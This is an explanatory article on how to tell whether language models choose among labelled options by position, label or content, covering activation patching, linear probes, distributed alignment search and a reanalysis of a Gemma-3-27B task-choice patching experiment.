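# Whether language models follow position, label or content when they choose among labelled tasks

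## Position, label and content in a labelled choice, and how activation patching tests them

A labelled choice is a prompt that lists several options, gives each a name and asks a language model to take one of them. Multiple-choice exam questions have this form, and so do many experiments on which tasks a model prefers. A minimal case reads: "Task A: translate this sentence. Task B: write a limerick. Choose one and do it." Suppose the model replies with a translation. It is natural to report that the model chose A, and the report is true, but it has three readings. The model may have taken whatever stood first. It may have gone by the name "A". Or it may have gone by the task, and would have translated the sentence wherever that option stood and whatever its name. ("Chose" means here only that the output names or carries out one option.)

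In this prompt, the translation task is both the first option and the option named "A", so the reply is equally consistent with choosing by position, label or content. If the model still translates when the list is reversed, it is evidently sensitive to what the options say. But at some point between reading the last option and writing the first word of its reply, the model may hold its choice as "the first one", as "A" or as "the translation", and replies alone do not show which. To find out, researchers change one of the model's internal states and see how this affects the reply.

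Four terms distinguish what a model might follow when it chooses. The *position* of an option, or its slot, is its place in the list, whatever its name. The *label* is the option's name, such as "A", "Task B" or "2". The *label index* is the label's rank in its own series, so A, X and 1 all come first and B, Y and 2 all come second. The *content* is what the option says, whether a task to do or the text of an answer. Label and label index need separate terms because renaming "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" changes the labels but not their indices.

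| Option in the prompt | Position | Label | Label index | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Task A: translate", at the top of the list | first | A | first | translation |
| "Task 1: translate", at the top of the list | first | 1 | first | translation |
| "Task B: translate", at the top of the list | first | B | second | translation |
| "Task A: translate", below the other option | second | A | first | translation |

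### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The prompt about the limerick is about twenty tokens long. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next and adds one to the sequence. It repeats this process many times to produce a reply.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At the start, this vector records little more than which token it belongs to. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the vector and adding its result back in, so that at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting values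 and everything the layers have written so far. The paper calls this vector the residual stream. It carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no computing itself, and what a layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so they can hold several pieces of information at once in different subspaces, meaning along different directions of the same vector. An *activation* is any internal value during a run. Here it usually means the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer.

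Attention moves information from one token to another. For each token, an attention head (a layer has many) assigns weights to that token and those before it, reads from their residual streams in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the token's own stream. The rest of the layer works on each token's vector separately. Because attention in these models doesn't read from later tokens, the vector of "A" in "Task A: translate this sentence" cannot contain anything about the translation task that follows. The vectors of "translate" and "sentence" can include information about the label. A vector can reflect a comparison of both options only if its token comes after both.

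One such token closes the user's message. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. In Google's Gemma models up to Gemma 3, an end-of-turn token follows the user's last word, then come a line break, a token that opens a new turn, the word "model" and another line break, and then the reply starts (Google, *Gemma formatting and system instructions*). Gemma 4 uses different tokens for the same purpose (Google, *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*). The end-of-turn token comes after the last option and adds no content to the message, so it is a plausible place for the model to gather the outcome of reading the message. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, intervened at this token in Gemma-3-27B, whose residual stream has 5,376 entries. The model produces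 the first word of the reply at the last line break, so the end-of-turn token can affect the reply only if attention carries information from it to later tokens.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. The *donor* is the prompt that supplies the activation and the *recipient* is the prompt that receives it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, who speak of source and destination, lay out the procedure in steps. For a labelled choice it goes like this:

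1. Pick a donor prompt on which the model chooses Task B and a recipient prompt on which it chooses Task A, and keep the two as alike as the experiment allows.
2. Run the model on the donor and store one activation, for instance the residual-stream vector of the end-of-turn token at layer 30.
3. Run the model on the recipient. When the computation reaches the same token and layer, overwrite the vector there with the stored one and let the remaining layers carry on.
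4. Compare the reply with the one the recipient gets without the patch.
5. Repeat for other layers, other tokens and many pairs of prompts.

The *flip rate* is the share of patched runs in which the choice differs from the recipient's unpatched choice.

The patched run combines one vector from the donor with the recipient's options, which later tokens can still attend to. If the patched vector encodes something like "the second one", later layers have to retrieve whichever option is second in the recipient. An internal state that specifies which option to retrieve, but is not itself the answer, is a *pointer*.

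Copying an activation from another prompt is a more selective test than setting it to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Its activations reflect many facts at once: the text is in English, it states where something is, and that thing is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation destroys all of this information together. A donor prompt about the Louvre changes the landmark and keeps the rest, while an Italian sentence about the Colosseum changes the language. A patch can therefore only reveal information on which the two prompts differ, so the choice of donor determines what the experiment tests. If the donor in a labelled choice differs from the recipient in order, labels and tasks all at once, a flip in the model's choice gives very little evidence about which of them the activation carried. The position, label and content readings make different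 predictions only when the prompts vary these features separately.

If the patch turns the choice from Task A to Task B, the activation can carry enough information to produce the donor's choice in this recipient, and later layers use that information. Heimersheim and Nanda call such an activation sufficient. The flip does not show that the model worked out its choice at that token. A vector at layer 30 contains the results of the layers below, including whatever attention brought in from other tokens, so it may only be relaying a choice formed elsewhere. Nor does the flip show that the activation is necessary, since another token might have worked just as well. Chance can also produce flips. With two options, a patch that erased the model's preference and left the choice to chance would flip about half of the choices, so a flip rate is hard to judge without knowing what an uninformative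 patch does to the same prompts.

An unchanged reply is even harder to interpret, because a patch can leave the output the same even when the patched component carries relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability methods for non-experts, overstates the case in saying that if the output stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else. Two toy circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda show why. In the first, a component C responds only when A and B are both active. Pasting the donor's value into A alone does nothing, because B still has the recipient's value, yet A carries part of what C needs. In the second, C responds when either A or B is active, so switching A off does nothing if B is active. Backup components, which contribute little until another component fails and then take over its function, can hide a component's role in a similar way. In a labelled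 choice, the model might store its choice at both the end-of-turn token and the line break that follows, so if only one were patched, the other could still determine the reply.

Patching at the wrong layer can also hide an effect. At an early layer, the information may not have reached the patched token yet. At a late layer, it may still be there, but the tokens that use it may have already received the recipient's original version at a lower layer, so replacing it no longer affects the choice. The patch also has no effect if both runs have the same value at that place, such as "first", however heavily the model relies on that value.

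### Why reading a variable does not show that the model uses it

Training a *probe* is another way to test what an activation contains, and it takes less computation than activation patching. A probe is a small separate model that predicts some variable from the activation. The usual probe is linear, which means it multiplies each entry of the activation vector $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$. If it predicts well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the activation carries information about the variable. Gilg and colleagues fit a linear probe to end-of-turn activations to predict how strongly a model prefers a task.

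The model may not use that information. The researcher finds the probe's weights $w$, but the model may have no layer that reads along the same direction. A layer's results stay in the residual stream until something erases them, so a vector can hold a good deal that no later layer uses. In a labelled choice, the prompt contains the position, label and content of every option, so a probe may well recover all three, including any that don't affect the reply.

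A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. If "A" always comes first in the training prompts, a probe for "the model will choose A" and a probe for "the model will choose the first option" have the same training data, so they are identical. Gilg and colleagues consider a related problem, that a probe for preference might only detect a task's topic. To check this, they fit a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents the task text but has no information about the preferences of the model under study. This comparison helps show what information the probe uses, but testing whether the choice depends on that information requires changing the activation and observing the reply.

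### Causal models and distributed alignment search

To predict what a patch should do, researchers write down a *causal model*, a small algorithm with named variables that they propose as a description of what the network computes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its mechanism with a fixed value. If that value is the one the variable would have had on a different input, this is an *interchange intervention*. Activation patching is an interchange intervention on a neural network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate it with addition. Their causal model of 17 + 25 has a variable for the carried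 one. If that variable is set to the value it has in 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the answer drops from 42 to 32. If some part of a language model does the job of the carry, then copying that part from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should also produce 32. For multiple-choice questions, *MIB* proposes a causal model in which one variable stores the position of the right answer and another stores the letter fetched from that position.

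The next step is to find the part of the network that corresponds to a variable. A variable need not have its own entries in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore learns a rotation. It rotates the recipient's vector, replaces a chosen number of the rotated coordinates with the donor's, rotates back and lets the network run on. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks, adjusts the rotation but not the network, until the outputs match the causal model's predictions for the same swap as often as possible. *Addressing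 divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, a different set of coordinates for the same vector.

Geiger and colleagues work through a case with two variables, $p$ and $q$. The causal model outputs "true" when both are true. A tiny network receives them as $x_1$ and $x_2$, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes two hidden values:

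$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. One hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores $p$. We can test this with (0, 1) as the recipient, whose hidden values are about −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) as the donor, whose $h_1$ is about 0.60. Under the causal model, making $p$ true in the recipient should yield "true", since $q$ is already true. But pasting in the donor's $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". The network does represent $p$ separately, but spreads it over both hidden values. Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we replace the recipient's first coordinate with the donor's and undo the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true",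 as predicted.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree. DAS fits its rotation to whatever causal model the researcher supplies, so a high accuracy is evidence for that model only over rivals tested the same way. Geiger and colleagues therefore also run DAS on causal models that reach the same answers through other intermediate steps. For a labelled choice, the natural rivals are causal models whose intermediate variable holds position, label or content.

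## What each hypothesis predicts when labels, positions and contents are swapped

Five hypotheses cover most of what a copied end-of-turn activation might hold when it changes the model's choice:

- Position: the activation holds something like "the first option", and later layers fetch whatever stands first in the recipient.
- Label: the activation holds a name such as "C", and later layers look for the option with that name. In a variant of this hypothesis it holds the label index, here "the third in its series".
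- Content: the activation holds the task, say "rhyme", and later layers find the option that offers it.
- Fixed output token: the model has already settled the next token of its reply, and later layers carry "C" to the output without consulting the recipient's options.
- Mixture: the activation holds several of these at once, or different ones on different prompts.

A label and a fixed output token are easy to confuse because both may be the letter "C". Later layers still have to match a label with an option in the recipient, whereas a fixed token goes straight into the reply.

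### A prediction table for four options

Two prompts offer the same four tasks under the same four letters, arranged differently, and ask the model to reply with only a letter.

| Slot | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: rhyme (chosen) | B: translate |
| 2 | A: translate | C: summarise |
| 3 | B: summarise | A: rhyme |
| 4 | D: list | D: list (chosen when unpatched) |

In the donor, the model chose the option that comes first, is labelled C and asks for a rhyme. In the recipient, those three features belong to three different options, so the reply depends on which feature the model follows.

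| What the copied activation holds | What later layers do with it in the recipient | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Position: "first" | take the option in slot 1 | B |
| Label: "C" (or label index: "third") | find the option with that name or rank | C |
| Content: "rhyme" | find the rhyme, now in slot 3 | A |
| Fixed output token: "C" | write it | C |
| Mixture | follow one cue or another | B, C and A in some proportion |
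| Nothing the model uses | keep the recipient's own choice | D |

The recipient's own choice, D, does not share its position, label or content with the donor's choice. If the model chooses D after patching, either the patch did not change the choice or the model chose D by chance. The test needs at least four options, one each for position, label and content, and one for no effect.

Both prompts offer the same tasks, so something must make the model choose differently in each. A sentence before the list could do this, for instance by asking for something playful in the donor and something practical in the recipient. But if the activation then carried "something playful" rather than "rhyme", later layers would probably still select the rhyme, and the reply would again be A. The content row therefore covers both the criterion for choosing and the chosen task.

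Chance flips matter here too. If a patch left the model guessing evenly among the four options, a hypothesis would gain support only if the model chose the predicted option more than a quarter of the time. But the model may instead default to one option when the patch disrupts its choice. In this example, a model that defaults to "A" will seem to follow content, and one that defaults to the first slot will seem to follow position. The researcher can keep such defaults from favouring any hypothesis by varying the arrangement over many pairs, so that each hypothesis predicts every slot and every letter equally often.

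A mixture of cues predicts replies split between letters, such as A and B, rather than a separate letter of its own. The model might represent a task's position on some prompts and its content on others, or it might represent both on every prompt and reply according to the stronger cue. Reply counts would look the same in both cases, but the probabilities of all four letters can help distinguish them. If A and B both rise in the same run, a single vector is probably supplying both cues.

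In the table, a label and a fixed output token both lead to "C". Renaming the donor's first three options from C, A and B to Z, X and Y, while leaving the recipient unchanged, separates the two predictions. A fixed output token now produces "Z", which is not a label in the recipient. If the activation holds the exact label, later layers have no matching option to select, so the patch should lose its effect and the reply should fall back to D or scatter. If it holds the label's index, the reply should still be C, because Z is third among X, Y and Z, and C is the third letter in the recipient's series. Position still leads to B and content to A. The researcher has to score "Z" as a possible reply, because a readout that compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D would miss it.

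These predictions assume that the model replies with a letter. If it starts the task immediately, its next token after the donor is the first word of a rhyme. A fixed output token and stored content would then both seem to produce a rhyme. Using a donor task that the recipient doesn't offer would distinguish the two explanations.

### Why two options are too few

Many experiments offer only two options. Suppose the donor lists "A: rhyme" first and "B: translate" second, and the model chooses the rhyme. There are three ways to rearrange the same labels and tasks in the recipient.

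| Recipient | Position predicts | Label predicts | Content predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A: translate", then "B: rhyme" | A | A | B |
| "B: rhyme", then "A: translate" | B | A | B |
| "B: translate", then "A: rhyme" | B | A | A |

In every row, two hypotheses predict the same reply, because there are three predictions and only two letters. A researcher who uses all three recipients can tell all three hypotheses apart, because the columns differ. An activation that held only a position would give A, B, B, and one that held only a label would give A every time.

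However, these replies can't always distinguish a patch that transmits content from one that does nothing. If the model simply prefers rhymes, its unpatched replies to these three recipients are B, B and A, exactly what the content hypothesis predicts. A patch that transmits "rhyme" would then produce the same replies as a patch with no effect. To detect an effect of content, the researcher needs a recipient in which the model would choose the translation without the patch.

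The results are harder to interpret if the model follows different cues in different runs. Suppose again that the model prefers rhymes, and that after a patch it follows position in a share $p$ of runs and label in a share $l$. Its choice should then flip in $p + l$ of runs on the first recipient, $l$ on the second and $p$ on the third. The researcher can solve for both shares, but only if each cue acts separately and at the same rate in every recipient. If the model follows position more often when the label agrees, the flip rate on the first recipient will exceed the sum of the other two.

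Another common test is to rename the options in the recipient, for example from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2". The donor's labels then no longer appear in the recipient, so any flips that remain cannot depend on finding the exact name. In the two-task patching experiment by Gilg and colleagues, this change lowered the flip rate only from about 84% to about 75%. But renaming changes neither position nor label index, so the remaining flips don't show which of the two the model follows. A recipient that lists "Task 2" above "Task 1" would separate them. If the donor chose Task A and listed it first, position predicts Task 2 and label index predicts Task 1. The donor's choice in the four-option example already separates position from label index, since C is third in the alphabet and first in the list.

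### What rearranging the options shows without patching

Researchers can also rearrange the options and compare the replies, without access to the model's activations. This takes far fewer resources and works on commercial models whose internals are closed. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes to only the labels or only the order from coupled changes, in which the texts move while the letters stay in order. Each of these three kinds of change keeps two of the three features (position, label and content) together.

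| What the researcher changes | What stays together | What the replies cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels move, texts stay in place | content and position | following the text from following the slot |
| Texts move, letters stay in order | label and position | following the letter from following the slot |
| Whole options move, labels included | label and content | following the letter from following the text |

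Coupled changes, which give an option a new position and a new letter together, are common, partly because they keep the format of an ordinary exam. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how much they could raise or lower the accuracy of GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT by ordering the options with knowledge of the right answer. On logical deduction questions with three options, the gap between the best and the worst order was 13 percentage points for GPT-4 and 74 for InstructGPT. They conjecture that a model changes its answer when it is unsure between its top two or three options and also favours certain positions. They have some evidence of the uncertainty, since the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions on which order mattered when asked whether more than one option could be a highly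 probable answer. But each position always had the same letter, so what they call positional bias could equally be a preference for certain letters.

Newer work has the same ambiguity. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moves the right answer through every slot of a list that typically runs from (A) to (D), and defines position bias as a preference for some orderings regardless of the options' content. Because the first slot is always (A), this measures position and label together. *PageRecall* (2026), which tests question answering from scientific papers, acknowledges the problem. Over 50 questions, its system answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D, which was also the last option, 22 times, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly. As a remedy, *PageRecall* asked each question with the texts in three arrangements and took a majority vote,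 which raised accuracy on a development set from 0.854 to 0.902. Only two answers changed, so the gain is slight evidence for the remedy. Such a vote would also work equally well against a preference for "D" and a preference for the end of the list.

Coupled changes can still test whether content matters at all. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, has models answer from the options alone and places the correct option in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignores what the options say and picks slot $j$ with probability $q_j$, then its accuracy when the correct option is in slot $j$ is also $q_j$. It must pick some slot, so

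$$q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 = 1,$$

and the four accuracies add up to one however lopsided its preference is. A clearly larger sum means that the texts themselves give something away. For Nova Pro, which served as the control, the sum was 1.085. That is a mean accuracy of 0.271, too close to the 0.25 of pure chance to count as a sign that the texts mattered, although the model did have a preference among the slots.

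Some researchers have moved or replaced labels to separate their effect from that of position, but their results disagree. Chujie Zheng and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on multiple-choice selection, moved the labels across positions and found that models mainly preferred particular label tokens. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, relies on this finding but notes that the direction of option bias is disputed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports the opposite for its legal questions. If the preference were for particular tokens, new labels should have redirected it, but the models kept leaning towards the last slot, and the labels changed only how strongly. For the Claude Sonnet model it tested, the pull was 0.415, 0.477 or 0.310 depending on the labels. The paper calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". The disagreement may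 well come from differences in models and questions, in which case neither label nor position matters more in general.

### How often models keep the option when the labels move

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relabelling result among these studies. LSIRM is the latent space item response model, a statistical method that isn't important for the relabelling test. Luo and colleagues gave 2,399 questions from four benchmarks to 18 open-weight models with 360 million to 32 billion parameters. They recorded each model's choice as the label to which it assigned the highest probability as the continuation of the prompt. Then they shifted the labels around the list so that every option got a new one, but kept the wording and order of the options the same.

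In 57.27% of the 43,182 pairs of choices, the model kept the same option and so changed its letter. In 18.86% it kept the letter and so changed its option, and in the remaining 23.87% it kept neither. Fifteen of the 18 models kept the option more often than the letter.

So these models did not mostly follow the letter. Luo and colleagues point out that they may have followed either the text or the position, because a model that kept the same option also kept the same position. A model that always took the first option without reading it would score 100% on keeping the option. The 18.86% is also hard to interpret. Of the choices that moved to another option, about 44% went to the one that now had the old letter. A random move would do so a third of the time in a four-option question but always in a two-option question, and about a tenth of the questions had two options. The pooled figure therefore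 doesn't establish how strongly the letters influenced the models' choices.

In another comparison, Luo and colleagues kept the labelled prompt the same and scored the answers by the likelihoods of either the labels or the full option texts. They then measured how closely questions with the same correct label grouped together on the map, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect grouping. Scoring labels instead of texts raised this measure by 0.063 for 17 of the models, with a 95% interval from 0.037 to 0.095. Adding labels to the prompt while still scoring the texts produced no clear increase. This suggests that part of the dependence on letters arises when the model has to produce a letter, rather than when it reads a labelled list. Length may also have affected the comparison, because labels are shorter than option texts and the likelihoods were not adjusted for this.

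Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested models with and without distinct option labels. They wrote 1,000 nonsense questions out of random words, each with four nonsense options, and picked one option at random as correct. The content gives no clue to the answer, so accuracy should be 25%. Each prompt began with five solved examples. In the runs that moved the correct answer to a chosen position, the examples had their correct answers in the same position, so a model could copy either the label ("always C") or the position ("always the third"). With ordinary letters, none of the 13 models averaged below 40%, and some exceeded 95%. When Nowak and colleagues put the same dash before every option and asked for the full text of the answer, median accuracy fell by between 12.5 and 52 percentage points, for several models almost to chance.

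When identical dashes replace the letters, there are no distinct labels or label indices to follow. The few models that still reached about 50% must have used something else, most plausibly position. However, the size of the fall reflects two changes together, because the models no longer saw letters in the prompt and no longer had to write one in the reply.

### Two factors in one bias score

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives a simple example of a preference that doesn't depend on the text of the options. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, what type of energy a radiator gives off. The question comes from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical. The researchers rotated the texts so that each appeared once under every letter. Phi-3-mini answered "A" all four times, which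 was right only when A was heat.

The probabilities are more informative than the replies. In the three arrangements where heat was no longer first, it still received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, while the task labelled A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Content had a strong influence but was narrowly outweighed. Either the letter or the position could have outweighed it, because A was always at the top.

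Ok and colleagues extend this to 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. A common measure of option bias is how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the letters, which they calculate as the standard deviation of the letters' shares. They show that this score combines how often the model chooses a different text when the texts rotate with how unevenly its answers are spread across the letters on the questions where its choice changes. They call the first quantity the flip rate, but it involves no patching, so *reordering rate* is a safer name here. The second is the *positional skew*.

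The proof is short. Let there be $K$ options and show each question in all $K$ rotations. If a model sticks to one text, its answers land once on every letter, and the question contributes an even share of $1/K$ to each. Only the other questions can make the totals uneven. Write $R$ for the reordering rate, $g$ for the letters' shares of the answers to those questions, $f$ for their shares of all answers and $u$ for the even distribution. Then

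$$f = (1-R)\,u + R\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f-u = R\,(g-u), \qquad \mathrm{SD}(f) = R \cdot \mathrm{SD}(g).$$

A model that slightly favours one label on many questions can have the same score as a model that always chooses that label on fewer questions. Suppose one model changes which text it chooses on 40% of four-option questions. On those questions, it answers "A" 55% of the time and each other letter 15% of the time. Another model changes its choice on only 16% of questions but always answers "A" to them. Both models answer "A" 37% of the time overall and each other letter 21% of the time, so both score 0.069.

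The reordering rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), and within a benchmark the choice tended to change on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture about uncertainty. The skew instead followed the model's general preference among the letters, which Ok and colleagues estimated from a separate 5% of the questions. When they divided that preference out of the model's probabilities, the skew shrank, but the model changed its choice of text almost as often as before. Multiplying each text's probabilities under an order and its reverse removed about a third of the changes. Some of that stability came from settling on a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

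The two factors are how often something other than content decides the choice and which option the model then chooses. They don't separate position from label, because the letters in these prompts name the slots. Ok and colleagues say that the letter preference they measure is also a position preference.

Most of these figures come from models far smaller than the largest commercial ones. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared small and frontier models on questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of answers from frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and 25% to 30% of answers from small models. The small models' changes went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, which the paper attributes to chance rather than a preference for some position. A strong tendency in a small model is therefore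 a poor guide to what a frontier model will do.

### Why a tendency in the replies does not identify the internal variable

Three models could each read every option and always choose the task the prompt favours, however the researcher arranges the list, yet store that choice differently. By the end of the message, one has stored "rhyme", another "first" and the third "C", and each works out its reply from what it stored. On the four-option donor, all three answer C. If the researcher rearranges that prompt, each model updates what it stores, and all three answer with the rhyme's new letter. Rearranging the prompt therefore can't distinguish them, and a behavioural study would correctly report that all three follow content. Their replies differ once the researcher copies the stored state into the recipient. The model that stored the task then answers A, the one that stored the position answers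 B and the one that stored the letter answers C.

The near absence of order effects in frontier models shows that their choices depend on what the options say. It doesn't establish how the models represent those choices internally, because they could still encode a pointer to the chosen option's slot at the end-of-turn token.

The inference fails in the other direction too. A model may answer "A" too often because a preference for that letter enters at the last step, when the model turns its final vector into probabilities. Its end-of-turn activation might still hold only content. Ok and colleagues in effect created such cases by taking stored output scores from models' runs on one benchmark, adding preferences for certain letters and recalculating the answers. Some of these additions made accuracy depend more on which letter held the right answer, even though no internal state had changed.

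Rearranging the list also changes the model's input from the first option onward, so a different reply may originate at any layer and any token. Ok and colleagues therefore describe their results as observable effects of option order and leave the internal mechanisms to be studied with targeted interventions. A percentage such as Luo and colleagues' 57.27% also pools 18 models and thousands of questions, so it could come from models that all follow the option a little more than half the time, or from some that nearly always do and others that rarely do.

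## Patching the choice between two tasks in Gemma-3-27B

Gilg and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, choose between two tasks, and copied the activation at the end-of-turn token from one ordering of the tasks into the other. They tentatively concluded that this token stores both the slot the model will pick and the task it prefers. Their results are good evidence that the token stores the slot, or the label that goes with it. The evidence that it stores the task is much weaker, because a copied task couldn't have caused many of the flips in choice that they counted.

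An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the prompt, which tells the model to choose one of two tasks and complete it, beginning the reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:". The two tasks follow under those labels, with Task A first. The tasks used include real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests that the model tends to avoid.

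From many such choices, the researchers fitted a score to each task, which they call its utility. The probability that the model chooses task $i$ over task $j$ is taken to be

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi(\mu_i - \mu_j),$$

where $\mu$ is a task's utility and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utility each have a probability of one half. The formula has no term for order, so it treats a task as equally attractive in either slot.

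### Copying the end-of-turn token from the reversed prompt

For the patching experiment, Gilg and colleagues took 100 tasks from across the utility range, which form 4,950 pairs. They ran each pair in both orders, five times per order. An *ordering* is one pair in one order.

Each ordering of a task pair was a recipient, and the reverse ordering was its donor. If the recipient lists "Task A: translate" and "Task B: limerick", the donor lists "Task A: limerick" and "Task B: translate". The researchers replaced the residual-stream vectors of the recipient's end-of-turn token with the donor's, either at all layers at once or at a single layer. They did the same for the line break that follows this token. In a pilot, patching only the line break had no effect, so the flips depend on the end-of-turn token, though the line break may add to them.

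Patching all layers flipped the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 orderings. The researchers also patched single layers, using 932 orderings per layer. The flip rate for these patches was near zero up to layer 24, rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from layer 28 to layer 34 and fell to near zero at layer 35.

At the early layers, this token probably did not yet carry the model's choice, and by layer 35 the information needed for the choice had already reached later tokens. Gilg and colleagues conclude that this transfer could happen anywhere from layer 28 to layer 34, but their results allow a narrower answer. A patch at layer 34 can't change what later tokens received from lower layers, so it would come too late if the transfer happened only at layer 29, for example. Since that patch still flipped more than half of the choices, later tokens must have received decisive information at about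 layer 34 in those orderings. The patches at layers 28 to 33 could work because the residual stream carried the pasted information up to about layer 34.

Gilg and colleagues add that the token still encodes the answer at later layers, because a probe can predict preferences from it well past layer 35. However, they trained those probes on prompts with a single task, so the results show that the token still reflects how much the model favours a task, but not necessarily which of two tasks it has chosen.

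### Changing the recipient's labels and tasks

In these runs, the donor and recipient differed only in task order. To find out what the activation carried, Gilg and colleagues varied the recipient for 200 source orderings, again patching all layers.

| Recipient | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Same two tasks, same labels | about 84% |
| Same two tasks, labels renamed to "Task 1" and "Task 2" | about 75% |
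| One of the two tasks replaced (two versions) | between the rates for no replacement and two |
| Both tasks replaced with unrelated ones | about 31% |

Each condition had between 189 and 395 usable orderings, which gives each rate a margin of error of roughly five or six percentage points.

Gilg and colleagues attribute 31 points of the 84% to position, because when both tasks are new, the donor's preferred task is absent and only something like "the second slot" could carry over. They attribute the other 53 points to task identity, a signal that affects the choice only if the preferred task is one of the options. On their account, flips are reliable with the original tasks because the two cues agree.

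In a reversed recipient, though, the two cues conflict, because the task the model chose in the donor is now in the other slot.

### Which flips a copied slot or a copied task can cause

Whether a given signal can cause a flip depends on what the model chose in both prompts before the patch. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* doesn't break its flip rates down this way, and the following analysis is not in the paper. If the model chooses consistently within each order, it chooses either the same task in both orders (a *same-task pair*) or the same slot in both orders (a *same-slot pair*). The paper mentions same-slot pairs in which the model always takes the first task.

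The table gives an example of each, again with "Task A: translate" above "Task B: limerick" in the recipient and the reverse in the donor.

| Kind of pair | Donor's choice | Recipient's unpatched choice | Copied slot or label leads to | Copied task leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | Task B (translate) | Task A (translate) | Task B, a flip | Task A, no flip |
| Same slot | Task A (limerick) | Task A (translate) | Task A, no flip | Task B, a flip |

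In a same-task pair, the model flips to the limerick, which it had turned down in both prompts. A stored preference for the translation can't explain this, but a stored "second" or "B" can. In a same-slot pair, only a stored task can cause the flip, because the slot and label are the same in both prompts.

The pooled rate mixes the two. If $s$ is the share of orderings that come from same-task pairs, and $f_{\text{task}}$ and $f_{\text{slot}}$ are the flip rates in same-task and same-slot pairs, then

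$$F = s\,f_{\text{task}} + (1-s)\,f_{\text{slot}}.$$

The flip rate $F$ would equal $s$ if the activation always transmitted only the slot, and $1-s$ if it always transmitted only the task. The observed 56.9% would fit a perfect slot signal if 56.9% of the orderings came from same-task pairs, and a perfect task signal if 43.1% did. It would also fit many mixtures of the two, so the flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing $s$.

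Gilg and colleagues don't report $s$ for these pairs, but *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* allows a rough estimate. The utilities fitted there agreed with about 87% of the model's choices. Because the utilities ignore order, they can be right about a same-slot pair in only one of its two orders. If both orders were equally common in those comparisons, the agreement could be at most $s + (1-s)/2$, so $s$ was at least $2 \times 0.87 - 1 = 0.74$. Those comparisons also favoured pairs with similar utilities, where order is most likely to decide the choice, so pairs drawn from the whole utility range may well include a larger share of same-task pairs.

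If this estimate carries over, at most 26% of the orderings in the patching experiment come from same-slot pairs. Even if a copied task had flipped every one of them, about 31 of the 56.9 points would still have to come from same-task pairs, so a copied task couldn't explain more than half of the flips. But the estimate comes from a different set of comparisons. Anyone with the unpatched choices can measure how the flips divide by sorting the orderings into same-task and same-slot pairs and calculating the two flip rates, without running the model again.

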